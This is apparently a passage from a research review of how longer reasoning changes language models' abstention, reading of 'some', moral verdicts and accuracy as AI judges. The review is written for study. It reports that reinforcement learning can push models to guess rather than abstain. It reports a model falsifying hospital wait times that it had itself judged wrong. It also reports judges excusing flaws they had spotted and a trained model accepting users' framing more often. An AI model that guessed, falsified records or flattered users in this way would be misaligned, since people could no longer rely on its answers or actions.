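| Training reward | Mean thinking tokens, unanswerable | Mean thinking tokens, answerable | Change in accuracy on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original models) | 1,261 | 1,055 | n/a |
| Correctness only | 1,170 | 1,068 | −2 points |
| Correctness and a length penalty | 243 | 275 | −9 points |
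| Correctness and stopping once the gap is found | 591 | 689 | −3 points |

All three rewards made the models better at abstaining. Rewarding correctness alone shortened the reasoning on unanswerable questions by only 7%, so shorter reasoning can't be the main reason for the improvement. The models probably improved because the training counted a justified abstention as a right answer. Stopping early also saved tokens. The plain length penalty saved even more, but it made the models worse at questions they could have answered.

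In *Abstain-R1*, Zhai, Liang and Kang agree that reinforcement learning can encourage guessing. They propose rewarding models for correctly identifying what is missing as well as for abstaining. This would also make the response more useful, because the user would know what to add.

### What "some" leaves open

A question can contain all the necessary information and still have two defensible answers because its wording can be read in two ways. Linguists call the inference from "some" to "not all" a scalar implicature. It isn't part of the literal meaning, and its strength varies from word to word. *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that "warm" suggests "not hot" much less reliably than "some" suggests "not all".

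A literal reading is therefore sometimes correct. Suppose a tester reports that some of the tests failed. If she has seen all the results, she almost certainly means that others passed, and a literal reader misses her point. But if she has seen only half of them, the literal reader is right not to assume that the others passed. The literal reading is also correct in a logic exercise.

Kou and colleagues, who found that thinking moved most open models towards the literal reading, also examined when the change happens. They cut off Qwen3-8B's reasoning at successive points and made it choose a reading of "some". The model chose the everyday reading 35.8% of the time with no reasoning, 52.0% after 128 tokens and 1.1% at the end of its reasoning. In 67.4% of its attempts, it chose the everyday reading at one of the early points and the literal one at the end. Qwen3-32B moved towards the literal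 reading without the early rise in everyday readings.

Longer thinking made Qwen3-8B's divided answers nearly unanimous, although the sentences were just as ambiguous. The test required the model to choose between the two readings, so it can't show whether the model would have mentioned both if allowed to.

Human experiments mostly show the opposite pattern. Adults take longer to reject "Some elephants are mammals" than to accept it, and they reject it less often under time pressure. This suggests that the everyday reading of "some" as "some but not all" takes people extra effort, though psychologists dispute the finding. A model that spends its extra effort checking what the sentence strictly implies will instead accept it.

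### Too much thought, or training for one answer

These failures have two main explanations. One is that long reasoning itself makes models drop alternative answers. The other is that training usually rewards a single right answer, so models learn to settle on one however long they think.

The results for "some" are the best evidence that the length of thinking itself matters, because Kou and colleagues changed only how much each model thought. Length made little difference in the other studies. Forcing Ni and colleagues' reasoning models to keep thinking did not worsen their predictions on disputed items, and more reasoning effort barely changed the *SimBench* scores.

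Changing the training reward has had larger effects. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, trained one copy of Qwen3-8B to give a single diagnosis from a patient's symptoms and another to list three, with a reward for each correct one. The lists scored 0.79 for correct diagnoses per set, compared with 0.62 for three separate answers from the single-answer model, and used an average of 677 tokens instead of 1,191. Asking the single-answer model for a list raised its score to 0.67, so most of the gain came from the training. However, the training also lowered the accuracy of the first diagnosis from 50% to 42%.

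Training on people's disagreements also helps. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) trained classifiers on the full spread of annotators' labels instead of the majority label. Across three datasets, the classifiers' predictions diverged 32% less from the annotators' labels on average, with no loss of accuracy. By contrast, Hu and colleagues found that training models to follow instructions improved their predictions by up to 40 points on questions where people agreed, but made them worse where people were most divided.

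It is less clear that verifiable rewards in particular are the cause. Ni and colleagues describe all their reasoning models as trained this way, but four of the five were smaller models that had learned by imitating text from DeepSeek-R1, which could explain the results. Kou and colleagues followed several models through training and measured how often they chose the everyday reading of "some" when answering without thinking. In OLMo 3, the share fell from 75.6% to 39.7% when the model learned from examples of reasoning. It was 78.2% when the original model was instead trained directly with reinforcement learning on mathematics. In Tülu 3, the share fell from 46.2% to 14.1% during training on preferred responses, and later training on verifiable rewards didn't change it. In OLMo 2, however, training on verifiable rewards lowered it from 37.2% to 24.4%.

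Training explains poor abstention and poor predictions of disagreement better than thinking length does, though the responsible training stage may differ between models. Length clearly affects how models interpret "some", but DeepSeek-V4 moved towards the everyday reading when it thought, so thinking doesn't always shift the interpretation in the same direction. A direct test would train two copies of one model, rewarding one for giving a single answer and the other for reporting how people split, and run both at several thinking lengths. If length is the cause, both copies should get worse at reporting disagreement as they think for longer, whereas if training is the cause, the copy trained to report the split should stay accurate.

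## Moral questions

The split among annotators is a sensible target for a model that predicts how people will read a post, but a weaker one for a moral question, because most people could be wrong about what is permissible. Researchers therefore mostly measure whether thinking changes a model's moral verdicts, and whether those verdicts agree with other models' or with its own on similar cases. None of these measures directly shows that a judgment improved.

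### Verdicts with thinking off and on

Madur used the same version of each model in both conditions, so differences in training can't explain his results. He wrote the 100 scenarios himself. Some are trolley problems, in which someone can save five people from a runaway trolley, but only if one other person dies. Others concern flag desecration, consensual cannibalism or predictive policing. For each scenario, the model judged whether the act was permissible and named the ethical framework it had used, choosing from six options. At least three quarters of the answers named either utilitarian ethics, which judges an act by its consequences for everyone affected, or deontological ethics, which judges an act by whether it breaks a duty or violates someone's rights.

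Madur ran each scenario three times in each mode and compared the majority answers.

| Model | Verdict changed | Stated framework changed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1% | 9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1% | 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 8% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 9% | 15% |

The two models with the most changed verdicts were also the two that wrote the most thinking tokens.

Madur concludes that thinking changes the stated rationale more often than the verdict. This is true of the counts, but a model chooses from six frameworks and only two verdicts, so random variation alone could change the framework more often. Both varied when he repeated a scenario at the same setting, the verdict on up to 7 of the 100 scenarios and the framework on 4 to 22, depending on the model and mode. A majority vote removes only some of this noise. No model moved significantly towards either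 main framework.

A model's label may not describe its reasoning either. Madur counted the words in the thinking text associated with each framework and checked whether the framework with the most words matched the label. It did at least 90% of the time for DeepSeek, Gemini and Qwen3.5, but only 58% of the time for GPT-5.5. Claude used too few of these words for a fair test.

*How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) tested whether reasoning makes models more utilitarian. GPT-4o, which doesn't reason before answering, was indecisive on one wording of the trolley problem but almost always chose to divert the trolley on two others. OpenAI's reasoning models chose to divert it on every wording. The reasoning models gave firmer answers, but both kinds of model mostly favoured the utilitarian option.

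### Agreement on disputed cases

Without thinking, Madur's five models all agreed on 79 scenarios and disagreed on 21. On those 21, the average number of agreeing pairs of models, out of ten possible pairs, rose from 5.4 to 6.7 with thinking. Agreement increased on ten scenarios, decreased on four and stayed the same on seven. On its own, this change would be statistically significant (*p* = 0.026), but Madur made about 20 comparisons, and the change is not significant after correcting for that.

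Another reason for caution is that the 21 scenarios were chosen because the models disagreed on them without thinking. Any disagreement due to chance would tend to shrink on a second run, even without thinking. The models already agreed on the other 79, so agreement there could only fall, and it fell on four. The disputed scenarios gained about 27 agreeing pairs of models and the others lost 16, a net gain of about 11 pairs in 1,000. Repeating the runs without thinking would show how much of the apparent convergence comes from this selection.

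Even real convergence would be hard to interpret. In one scenario, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a stranger off a footbridge into its path. Without thinking time, only Gemini judged this permissible. If thinking time changed Gemini's answer, the models would agree more, but philosophers still dispute whether the first answer was wrong.

### The same act by different people

Madur reports that thinking made three of the five models more consistent, and none less consistent, when a scenario varied a person's background. He used ten sets of three versions each and counted a set as inconsistent if the verdict differed between versions. With thinking, DeepSeek's inconsistent sets fell from three to one. GPT-5.5's and Qwen3.5's each fell from two to one, so the reported improvement for each of those models is a difference of one set. The detailed results list only DeepSeek and GPT-5.5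 as improving, and the Qwen3.5 figure appears later, in the discussion. Claude and Gemini each had one inconsistent set both with and without thinking.

The last inconsistency may be justified. In one set, a parent steals food from a supermarket. The first parent is unemployed and has children who haven't eaten for two days, the second is waiting for a delayed paycheck, and the third is a middle-class professional who simply doesn't pay. Without thinking time, DeepSeek excused the first two and condemned the third. The parents differ in need as well as social class, so most people would also judge them differently. If this is the set that kept every model from a perfect score, a model would have had to judge these parents less well to get one.

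### Changing only how the question is asked

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) reports a much larger test, which found moral verdicts less stable. The test used 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. A model could blame the narrator, the other party, both or neither, or give no verdict. The researchers changed the format of the request without adding facts, for example by asking for the explanation before the verdict, or by moving the same instructions into the system message, where developers put standing instructions.

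On a sample of 1,200 edited and unedited posts, four reasoning models changed between 17.2% (o3-mini) and 22.9% (QwQ-32B) of their verdicts. Ordinary models were about as unstable. Asking them to explain first changed 22.8% of their verdicts on unedited posts, and moving the instructions changed 22.5%. Some of these changes are noise, since the ordinary models gave different verdicts on 4% to 13% of posts when the researchers ran the same request three times. The reasoning models presumably had some of this noise too.

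Verdicts were less stable when models checked their own conclusions. When the reasoning contained such checks in all three formats, the verdicts agreed 37.9% of the time, compared with 76.2% when it contained none. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva describe QwQ's repeated "but wait" as performative because it lengthens the reasoning without settling the verdict. The difficulty of the posts could explain the lower agreement equally well. When one model checked itself on a post, the others did so 85.2% of the time, which suggests that hard posts prompt both the checking and the unstable verdicts.

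Madur's models, by contrast, gave both versions the same verdict in at least nine of ten reworded pairs. But he tested only ten pairs, and his models chose between two answers instead of five. On the Reddit posts, about half of the format-related changes among ordinary models altered whether the narrator was to blame. The rest were smaller, such as a move from blaming the narrator to blaming both sides. Even counting only the changes that altered whether the narrator was to blame, the format would affect the verdict in roughly one post in ten.

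### Acting on a stated judgment

A model can also contradict itself by doing what it says is wrong. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Principled Under Pressure*, had Claude and GPT models write scenarios in which breaking a rule brings some advantage, and presented each to other models in two ways. In one scenario, Dana works in a hospital office where the average emergency wait is 38 minutes. A bonus for waits under 30 minutes would pay for three jobs, including hers. She can record 38 minutes, alter some entries to get 29, or ask for an extension. When asked what Dana should do, the small open model OLMo-3 chose the honest figure. When told that it was Dana and had to answer at once, it recorded 29 minutes in 20 of 32 attempts.

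In 19% of the scenarios where OLMo-3 sometimes chose the violation, it usually took an action it had judged wrong. When Reblitz-Richardson removed the incentive, the share fell to 10%. He then had the model write up to 512 tokens before acting, either reflecting on what was at stake or restating the situation without evaluating it. Reflection lowered the probability of the violating choice by 7.7 percentage points more than restating did. For Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the difference was 35.0 points.

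The restating task shows that the content of the extra text mattered, which makes this better evidence than most comparisons of thinking with no thinking. In OLMo-3, a single sentence naming the relevant norm produced about a third of the effect. But the models had reasoned before stating their judgments and had originally acted without reasoning. Letting them reason before acting also removed that difference, so part of the gain may come from comparing two reasoned answers instead of a reasoned answer and a snap one. Reflection also reduced violations by about the same proportion when there was no incentive to resist.

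Reblitz-Richardson next had Claude and GPT models write scenarios in which following a rule does harm. An employee must get written approval before acting, but waiting will cause a loss to a third party who isn't there. The employee can follow the rule, openly break it to prevent the loss, or contact the approver, which keeps to the rule but comes too late. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b broke the rule to protect the third party in 140 of 258 scenarios before reasoning and in 65 after. It switched directly between protecting the third party and following the rule in 44 scenarios, and in 42 of those it switched to following the rule. Reflection also made OLMo-3 and Llama 3.1 less likely to protect the third party, although Llama 3.1 mostly switched to contacting the approver.

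The actions gpt-oss-20b chose after reasoning also matched its reasoned judgments better, in 25 of the 31 cases that allowed a comparison. It therefore became more consistent while protecting fewer people. Whether that is worse depends on the reader's view of approval rules. Reblitz-Richardson, the only human reviewer, chose to protect the third party in nine of the ten scenarios he checked, but an employer might want an AI agent to wait for permission even when waiting does some harm.

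In other studies of judgment and action, thinking doesn't consistently help. In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o's responses matched its stated values 45.1% of the time without slow thinking and 42.2% with it. Reblitz-Richardson points out that this test compared general values with free-text responses and had no filler task of equal length. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) asked seven families of models to allocate healthcare between patients. Thinking raised the models' scores for responsibility for disease and deprivation, but it also raised the share of decisions left to chance from 81.5% to 88.0%. Two families account for most of that rise. DeepSeek-V4-Pro picked one particular patient 32.8% of the time without thinking and 1.7% with it, while five of the seven families rarely picked that patient with or without thinking.

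### Rewarding good arguments

*Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026) tests whether training a model to argue well improves its verdicts, using a small Gemma 4 model from Google. The 156 moral dilemmas came from four nineteenth-century novels, including *Les Misérables*. For each dilemma, the model wrote eight arguments from an assigned ethical framework and then judged them against each other in pairs. Training rewarded the arguments that won. The reward applied only to the visible answers, not to the thinking text.

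| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options swap places, ambiguous dilemmas | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Sides with whichever party tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picks the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model became much more consistent on the first test without getting better at the others. Its advice also became blunter, with more use of "must" and "should". It got worse on the fables, the only test with agreed right answers. The measured rate of framing acceptance depends heavily on the scorer, but it also rose, from 54.3% to 58.6%, when a larger Gemma model did the scoring.

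Consistency was also easy to produce without training. When De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues put four worked examples in the prompt, the original model changed its verdict in only 2.1% of swaps and accepted the user's framing in 29.0% of replies.

The trained model was more likely to accept the user's framing when it thought for longer. Each extra 100 words of thinking was associated with 48% higher odds of accepting it. For example, if a reply had a 20% chance of accepting the framing, one with 100 more words of thinking would have a 27% chance. Neither the original model nor a version whose training also acted on the thinking text showed this link.

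This figure is a correlation, because the researchers did not control how long the model thought. A persuasively framed post could cause both longer thinking and acceptance. Longer thinking also can't explain why training raised acceptance overall, since the trained model thought slightly less than the original on these posts. The result is a warning about one kind of training, and it doesn't measure how much thinking makes models easier to sway in general.

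### What deliberation does to people

The dual-process model once gave psychologists a clear account of how deliberation changes moral judgment. As Patil et al. (2021) describe it, an automatic, emotional system favours deontological decisions and a slower reasoning system supports utilitarian ones. People who stop to think should then be more willing to push a stranger off a footbridge to save five others. Joshua Greene, the model's main proponent, also argued that utilitarian judgments are more reliable because they come from the reasoning system.

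*Reflection and reasoning in moral judgment* (Paxton, Ungar and Greene, 2012) reported two experiments in support of the model. In the first, participants gave more utilitarian answers to moral dilemmas if they had first solved trick puzzles meant to make them more reflective. In the second, participants read about consensual incest between adult siblings, along with a strong or a weak argument that it was acceptable. The strength of the argument affected their judgments more when they had time to reflect on it.

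Neither result has held up well. *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* (2022), which reuses the original title, reports two preregistered replications of the second experiment, both with Czech students. In one, with 347 students, neither the strength of the argument nor two minutes of reflection made a difference. In the other, with 717, a strong argument had a very small effect, which was the same with and without time to reflect. FORRT's *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists two more failed attempts, including one to repeat the puzzle experiment.

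The wider literature gives the theory little more support. Rehren (2024), in *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction*, combined 68 results from experiments with 14,003 participants in total. The experimenters had manipulated participants' capacity to deliberate, for example with a time limit or a distracting task. The average effect was in the predicted direction but not statistically significant. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of the field, adds that researchers have tended to cite the supportive studies and overlook the others.

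Bago and De Neys questioned the theory's assumption that people who give utilitarian answers first feel a deontological impulse and then overcome it by deliberating. In *The intuitive greater good* (2019), they asked people for a quick first answer to each dilemma and then for a considered one. Most people whose considered answer was utilitarian had already given that answer the first time. In a reply to De Neys, *Dual-process moral judgment beyond fast and slow* (2023), Greene accepts that these dilemmas don't set a fast process against a slow one, but maintains that studies of people with brain lesions show separate emotional and rational processes.

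These results resemble Madur's in that extra thought leaves most verdicts unchanged. The comparison is loose, because people remember their first answer when they give a considered one, whereas Madur's models started fresh in each mode.

What people think about seems to matter more than how long they think. In *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms*, Ng, Luke and Gawronski (2023) ran three experiments in which some participants considered reasons for their choice while others answered intuitively or thought about their intuitions. Considering reasons made people more responsive to moral norms, however long they took, and had no reproducible effect on how they responded to consequences. This is the opposite of what the dual-process model predicts, and close to what Reblitz-Richardson found when AI models reflected before acting. People may find it easier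 to give a rule as a reason than to explain how they weighed outcomes, much as students who analysed their taste in jam relied on qualities that were easy to name.

### From consistent to better

Suppose moral questions have right answers, yes or no, and a researcher writes 100 pairs of scenarios that differ only in an irrelevant detail. Both scenarios in a pair then have the same right answer, so a model that answers them differently is wrong about exactly one. If a model contradicts itself on 20 pairs, it makes 20 mistakes on those pairs. On each of the other 80 it is either right twice or wrong twice, so its total could be anywhere from 20 to 180 mistakes out of 200. If thinking cuts the contradictions to ten pairs, the range becomes 10 to 190. Contradictions therefore prove that a model makes some mistakes, but a low number of contradictions doesn't show that it makes few.

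Agreement between models is better evidence, but only if they make their mistakes independently. If five models are each right 60% of the time and err independently, a unanimous verdict is right with probability

0.6⁵ / (0.6⁵ + 0.4⁵) = 88%.

If the five models always make the same mistakes, a unanimous verdict is right only 60% of the time, the same as a single model's. Their mistakes probably overlap in part, since the models learn from much of the same text. Madur notes that famous dilemmas and the usual answers to them are almost certainly in the training data of all five.

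A defender of reflective equilibrium, a method of moral reasoning associated with the philosopher John Rawls, would object that this arithmetic assumes a right answer that nobody can look up. A person using the method starts with judgments about particular cases that she makes calmly and confidently, then looks for principles that explain them. When a principle and a judgment conflict, she revises whichever has less support, and she continues until they fit. On this view, moral judgments can only be checked against other moral judgments, so a verdict that still holds after this process is better justified than one that doesn't. The defender would see progress when reflection stops OLMo-3 from falsifying Dana's figures, and would also say that a model has not yet reached a considered judgment if its verdict on a Reddit post depends on the format of the request.

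The defender need not welcome every gain in consistency. Reflective equilibrium requires revising principles as well as judgments, so a reflective person who saw that applying an approval rule would harm a stranger would ask whether the rule needs an exception. The models mostly moved towards the rule instead. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues' trained model gave steadier verdicts but accepted the user's framing more often. By the defender's standard, these models applied a principle or a premise without examining it.

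The sceptic replies that even a complete equilibrium depends on where it starts. Someone with cruel convictions can find principles that fit them, and more reflection will make the whole set more consistent. A model's starting judgments come from its training, and thinking for longer gives it no new moral evidence. The sceptic would add that people trust deliberation too readily. *Morality, Normativity, and the Good System 2 Fallacy* (De Neys, 2020) criticises the assumption that deliberate thinking is correct by definition. Some philosophers go further and hold that facts about how people reach moral judgments can't settle what is right (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Morality and Cognitive Science*).

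The sceptic is right about the experiments so far, because either better judgment or greater rigidity could raise consistency or agreement. But the defender has a good answer to the demand for an outside standard. The sceptic's example works only because we are confident that cruelty is wrong, and that confidence is itself a considered judgment.

Both could accept a test that penalises rigidity. Researchers would vary details that nearly everyone considers irrelevant, such as a thief's nationality, and details that nearly everyone considers relevant, such as whether the children are starving. The score would be

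*discernment* = share of relevant changes that alter the verdict − share of irrelevant changes that alter it.

A model scores 0 if it always gives the same verdict or answers at random. If longer thinking improves moral judgment, the score should rise with the number of thinking tokens. If it only makes the model less likely to change its verdict, both shares should fall together. The test would settle little about the footbridge case, because people disagree about which details are relevant.

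## AI judges given more time

Tests of AI judges give firmer evidence than moral dilemmas do about how extra thinking affects a verdict. Researchers can plant a known mistake in the design of an experiment and see whether an AI judge finds it, which they cannot do with a moral dilemma. The tasks range from ones where an expert can point to the flaw to ones that depend on an expert's taste, and some models have attempted both.

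### Finding a planted flaw

Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (*Tampered ML*, 2026) gave models 1,858 pairs of experiment designs and asked which design in each pair was sounder. One design describes an experiment from a published machine learning paper, and the other is the same text with a single flaw added. The median design is about 1,050 words long, and the median edit changes 2% of the text. In a fifth of the pairs, the flaw is a confounded comparison, in which a second factor changes along with the one under study, so nobody can tell which caused the result. Other flaws include letting a method see the test data in advance and measuring something other than what the experiment claims to measure.

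Judges may favour a design because of its position, so each model saw every pair in both orders, as in Mule and colleagues' test of research forecasts. With *N* pairs, the two scores are

*per-order accuracy* = (right answers with the original first + right answers with the original second) / 2*N*

*both-orders accuracy* = (pairs answered correctly in both orders) / *N*.

Random guessing gives 50% on the first score and 25% on the second. A model that always picks the design it sees first also gets 50% on the first score, but 0% on the second. The share of pairs on which the order decided the verdict is twice the gap between the two scores. Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 66% on the first and 43% on the second, so the order decided its verdict on nearly half the pairs. The two best models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, scored 78% to 79% in both orders, and the order decided their verdicts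 on about one pair in six.

Ebadian and colleagues also varied reasoning effort on a sample of 1,000 pairs. Both-orders accuracy rose with effort in every model that had an adjustable setting, with smaller gains at the higher settings. This is the expected result if more thinking improves judgment. But extra thinking did not make up for a weaker model. Opus 5 at its lowest effort matched or beat most other models at their best setting.

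The researchers had removed pairs that several models already solved in both orders, so these gains from thinking are on hard pairs. Some of the benchmark's answers are also disputable. Reviewers with graduate training in machine learning checked 210 pairs, and the researchers used the results to estimate that 86% of the benchmark is valid. Of the reviewed pairs that three strong models had all missed, only 66% were valid. In most of the rejected pairs, the reviewers agreed that the edit changed the experiment but thought the new version was a legitimate alternative or a trade-off. Some of the remaining "errors" are therefore reasonable disagreements, even though the task was designed to have right answers.

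### Seeing a flaw and excusing it

Many of the real errors involved flaws that the model identified when it saw the same pair in the other order. When a model got a pair right in only one order, it was usually the order with the original first. Ebadian and colleagues had another model compare the judge's explanation in those cases with a description of the planted flaw. Opus 4.6 had identified the flaw in 92% of them, yet it chose the flawed design when the order was reversed. In one example, a model treated the exclusion of certain failures from a win rate as a red flag in one order but praised it in the other for isolating the effect under study.

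Models also treated a method as valid because it was common, repeated the justification given for the flawed design, or mistook a detailed procedure for a rigorous one. The last mistake resembles what Pradhan and Goley found when an analyst in a workplace chat gave a precise but impossible statistic.

The evidence on length doesn't show that longer thinking makes these habits worse, although they look like rationalisation. On pairs they judged correctly in both orders, several models thought for longer and were less confident when the flawed design came first. If they had mostly used the extra tokens to justify their verdict, their confidence should have gone up. However, the models chose how long to think, so their lower confidence may only mean that they found this order harder.

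Hints helped Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro a good deal on 896 hard pairs. Both models improved when told that one design contained a flaw, and improved most when also told the type of flaw. A judge of real proposals wouldn't have that information. But both models also improved when they received a separate review of each design, with the problems sorted by severity and no mention of tampering. This suggests they needed help deciding which problem mattered most, and spending longer looking for problems doesn't necessarily provide that help.

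In practice, judges often have to assess a proposal with nothing to compare it to. When models rated each design on its own from 0 to 100, every model was 4 to 19 percentage points less accurate than in the paired test. Opus 5 was still the most accurate, but it rated the original higher only 68.8% of the time.

### How researchers labelled proposals by taste

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can predict which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher prefers. Neither proposal had a planted flaw.

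Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the 135 proposals, three for each of 45 research questions. Baig and colleagues recruited ten researchers with six months to four years of AI safety experience and assigned four of them to each question. Each researcher first worked alone, scoring every proposal from 1 to 5 and rating their confidence for the whole question as weak, medium or strong. The four then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The schedule allowed about six minutes of solo work and four minutes of discussion per proposal.

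The benchmark includes only pairs of proposals for which a researcher had strong confidence about both after the discussion and scored them at least two points apart. Limiting how often any proposal could appear left 92 pairs. For each pair, that researcher's preference is treated as the correct answer, and one person supplied about 40% of the answers.

To estimate how well an expert would do, Baig and colleagues used the scores of the other discussion pair, who had not talked to the researcher behind the answer. For each of the two proposals, they drew one of those people's scores at random. The preferred proposal had the higher score 77% of the time. When they counted only people who had scored both proposals, the figure was 83%, but this covered only 50 of the 92 pairs of proposals.

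### What effort did for taste

Nineteen models scored between 41% and 60% at their highest tested settings, where guessing gives 50%. Opus 5, which was close to the top on planted flaws, got 51%. Fable 5 did best, rising from 48% at low effort to 60% at maximum effort. It also rose from 46% to 58% in a harder format, where it scored one proposal at a time. No other model improved with effort in both formats.

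On 92 pairs, a 12-point gain is 11 more right answers, and each score has a standard error of about 5 points. With so many models in the test, one might improve by luck. Fable 5 also improved on the 52 pairs that remain without the four most common proposals, reaching 62% against an estimated 70% for researchers. This is some reassurance, but those pairs are part of the same 92. Effort also generally helped less when the prompt asked models for their own preference instead of a prediction of the researcher's.

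Newer models did not do reliably better than older ones. The oldest model tested, Claude Haiku 4.5 from October 2025, scored 56%. The newest, Opus 5 from July 2026, scored 51%, and three GPT-5.6 models released the same month each scored 48%. With so few pairs, gaps this small may be noise, but there is no sign in these scores that general progress in AI has brought models closer to these researchers' taste.

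Some errors came from models focusing on how well a proposal answered the research question, which the instructions had told them not to do. They did this mostly when both proposals had been written for the same question. Fable 5 got 69% right on pairs from different questions and 31% on the 18 pairs that shared one. Hiding the question raised the accuracy of five leading models on those 18 pairs by an average of 17 points. All five were running at maximum effort, so long thinking had not corrected the mistake.

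Models that score low on this task can still show good research judgment in other settings. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), models chose a series of experiments on eight machine learning problems, and a separate agent carried them out. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best human attempts. The model could learn from each result before choosing the next experiment, whereas a judge of written proposals has no results to learn from, however long it thinks.

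### Whether discussion improved the labels

The labels also involve a test of extra deliberation by people. Baig and colleagues report that discussion, combined with a filter for strong confidence, raised agreement with researchers in the other pair from 53% to 68%. The figures for each confidence level show how much of this increase came from discussion.

| Stated confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
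|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All judgments | 53% | 49% |

Across all judgments, agreement between the researchers fell from 53% before discussion to 49% after. Keeping only the strongly confident judgments raised agreement from 53% to 59% before any discussion took place. Among those judgments, agreement then rose to 68% after discussion. This is the best evidence that discussion helped, but it rests on 76 comparisons before and 65 after, and a nine-point difference between samples that small could easily be chance.

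The two groups of strong judgments also differ, because researchers could change their confidence as well as their scores. Suppose a researcher has ten strong preferences and outsiders share six of them. During the discussion she learns that two of the other four are contentious and lowers her confidence in them to medium. Agreement among her strong preferences rises from 60% to 75%, though she hasn't changed her mind about any proposal. Agreement fell in the weak and medium rows, as one would expect if disputed judgments moved down into them. In that case, discussion would still be useful for showing researchers which of their opinions to trust, but it wouldn't have improved the opinions.

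Baig and colleagues checked whether simply pooling two people's views could explain the result. Averaging the partners' scores from before the discussion gave only 57% agreement, which makes pooling an unlikely explanation, although the 68% still comes from judgments selected by their later confidence. Isolating the effect of discussion would require following the same judgments from before to after, and giving other researchers the same extra time to reread the proposals alone. Rereading might explain part of the higher agreement, since 17% of the 129 disagreements that came up in the discussions arose because one person had misread the proposal. More time alone seems less likely to settle the 23% that came from different expectations about matters such as how well a technique would generalise, or the 21% that came from different weights on importance, novelty and feasibility.

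### Judges with thinking on and off

Other studies compare judges that think before answering with judges that answer at once. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested three small Qwen3 models on RewardBench, a set of prompts that each come with a better and a worse response. The table shows the accuracy of the largest model, which has 4 billion parameters. The rubric was a written list of criteria for the judge to apply.

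| Type of comparison | Direct answer | Direct answer with a rubric | Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 95.1% | 93.2% | 96.1% |
| Difficult chat | 60.1% | 68.9% | 78.8% |
| Safety | 84.2% | 95.3% | 87.7% |
| Reasoning | 77.1% | 78.5% | 96.1% |

Thinking added 10.5 points on average with less than twice the computation, while combining several direct answers added about one point with three times the computation. The large gain on difficult chat matters because those comparisons depend on subtle differences in quality, not only on calculation. Thinking also raised the consistency of the model's verdicts from 86.6% to 91.8% when a prompt claimed that 90% of people preferred one of the responses.

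The exception was safety, where the rubric did better than thinking in the two larger models. The rubric described what a correct refusal contains and included a warning against refusing harmless requests. The smallest model scored below 50% on both safety and difficult chat with or without thinking, and the rubric slightly lowered its safety score. A judge seems to need a certain level of ability before either thinking or a rubric helps.

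*Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen3 judges of up to 8 billion parameters with thinking on and off, using RewardBench and two other benchmarks. Thinking improved judgments most in mathematics and code, while judgments about safety and knowledge improved little and sometimes got worse. The paper's analysis of individual cases suggests that thinking helped when the judge had to check steps or test a response for consistency. On simple facts, the two modes usually gave the same verdict. Thinking did harm when it brought in criteria irrelevant to the question. For example, a judge comparing two answers to a request for a date might consider which gives more background and prefer the fuller answer, even though its date is wrong.

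Both studies used small models released in 2025, and effects like these often weaken or disappear in newer models. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, retested 50 widely cited claims about language models on 20 models released up to September 2026. The effect had largely disappeared for 44% of the claims and had weakened for another 34%. Of ten claims about models as judges, reviewers and raters, three persisted or grew stronger. Judges' preference for their own output grew, while their preference for longer answers weakened. The exact gains from thinking in the Qwen3 studies probably won't hold for current judges, but much stronger models also did better on planted flaws with more effort.

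### Judging whether a step was possible

In *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), more effort improved most of a judge's verdicts but made one kind worse. GPT-5.6 models judged recordings of AI agents operating a computer. Each of the 305 tasks had subgoals, about nine on average, that the agent had to complete in order. For every step, the judge identified the subgoal the agent was aiming at and judged whether that subgoal was feasible, whether the step made progress and whether it completed the subgoal. Some subgoals were impossible, such as choosing a menu option that didn't exist.

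The table shows how well the largest judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, matched human labels. Scores are F1 out of 100, with "yes" and "no" answers weighted equally even when one is rarer. The last column shows how well a second person, working independently, matched the same labels.

| What the judge decided | No reasoning | Low effort | High effort | Maximum effort | Second person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal the step aimed at | 94.5 | 95.8 | 97.0 | 97.0 | 98.4 |
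| Whether the subgoal was feasible | 67.5 | 65.9 | 65.8 | 61.9 | 91.6 |
| Whether the step made progress | 69.5 | 65.2 | 69.8 | 74.7 | 94.1 |
| Whether the step completed the subgoal | 67.8 | 86.8 | 93.3 | 94.3 | 97.6 |

More reasoning effort helped a lot with judging completion, where the judge can look for evidence on the screen. On feasibility, Sol got worse because it became too optimistic. It labelled 9.7% of cases "not feasible" without reasoning and 5.1% at maximum effort, compared with 15.3% for humans. The mid-sized model, GPT-5.6 Terra, also scored lower at maximum effort (62.0) than without reasoning (65.2). The smallest, GPT-5.6 Luna, scored 58.9 in both settings.

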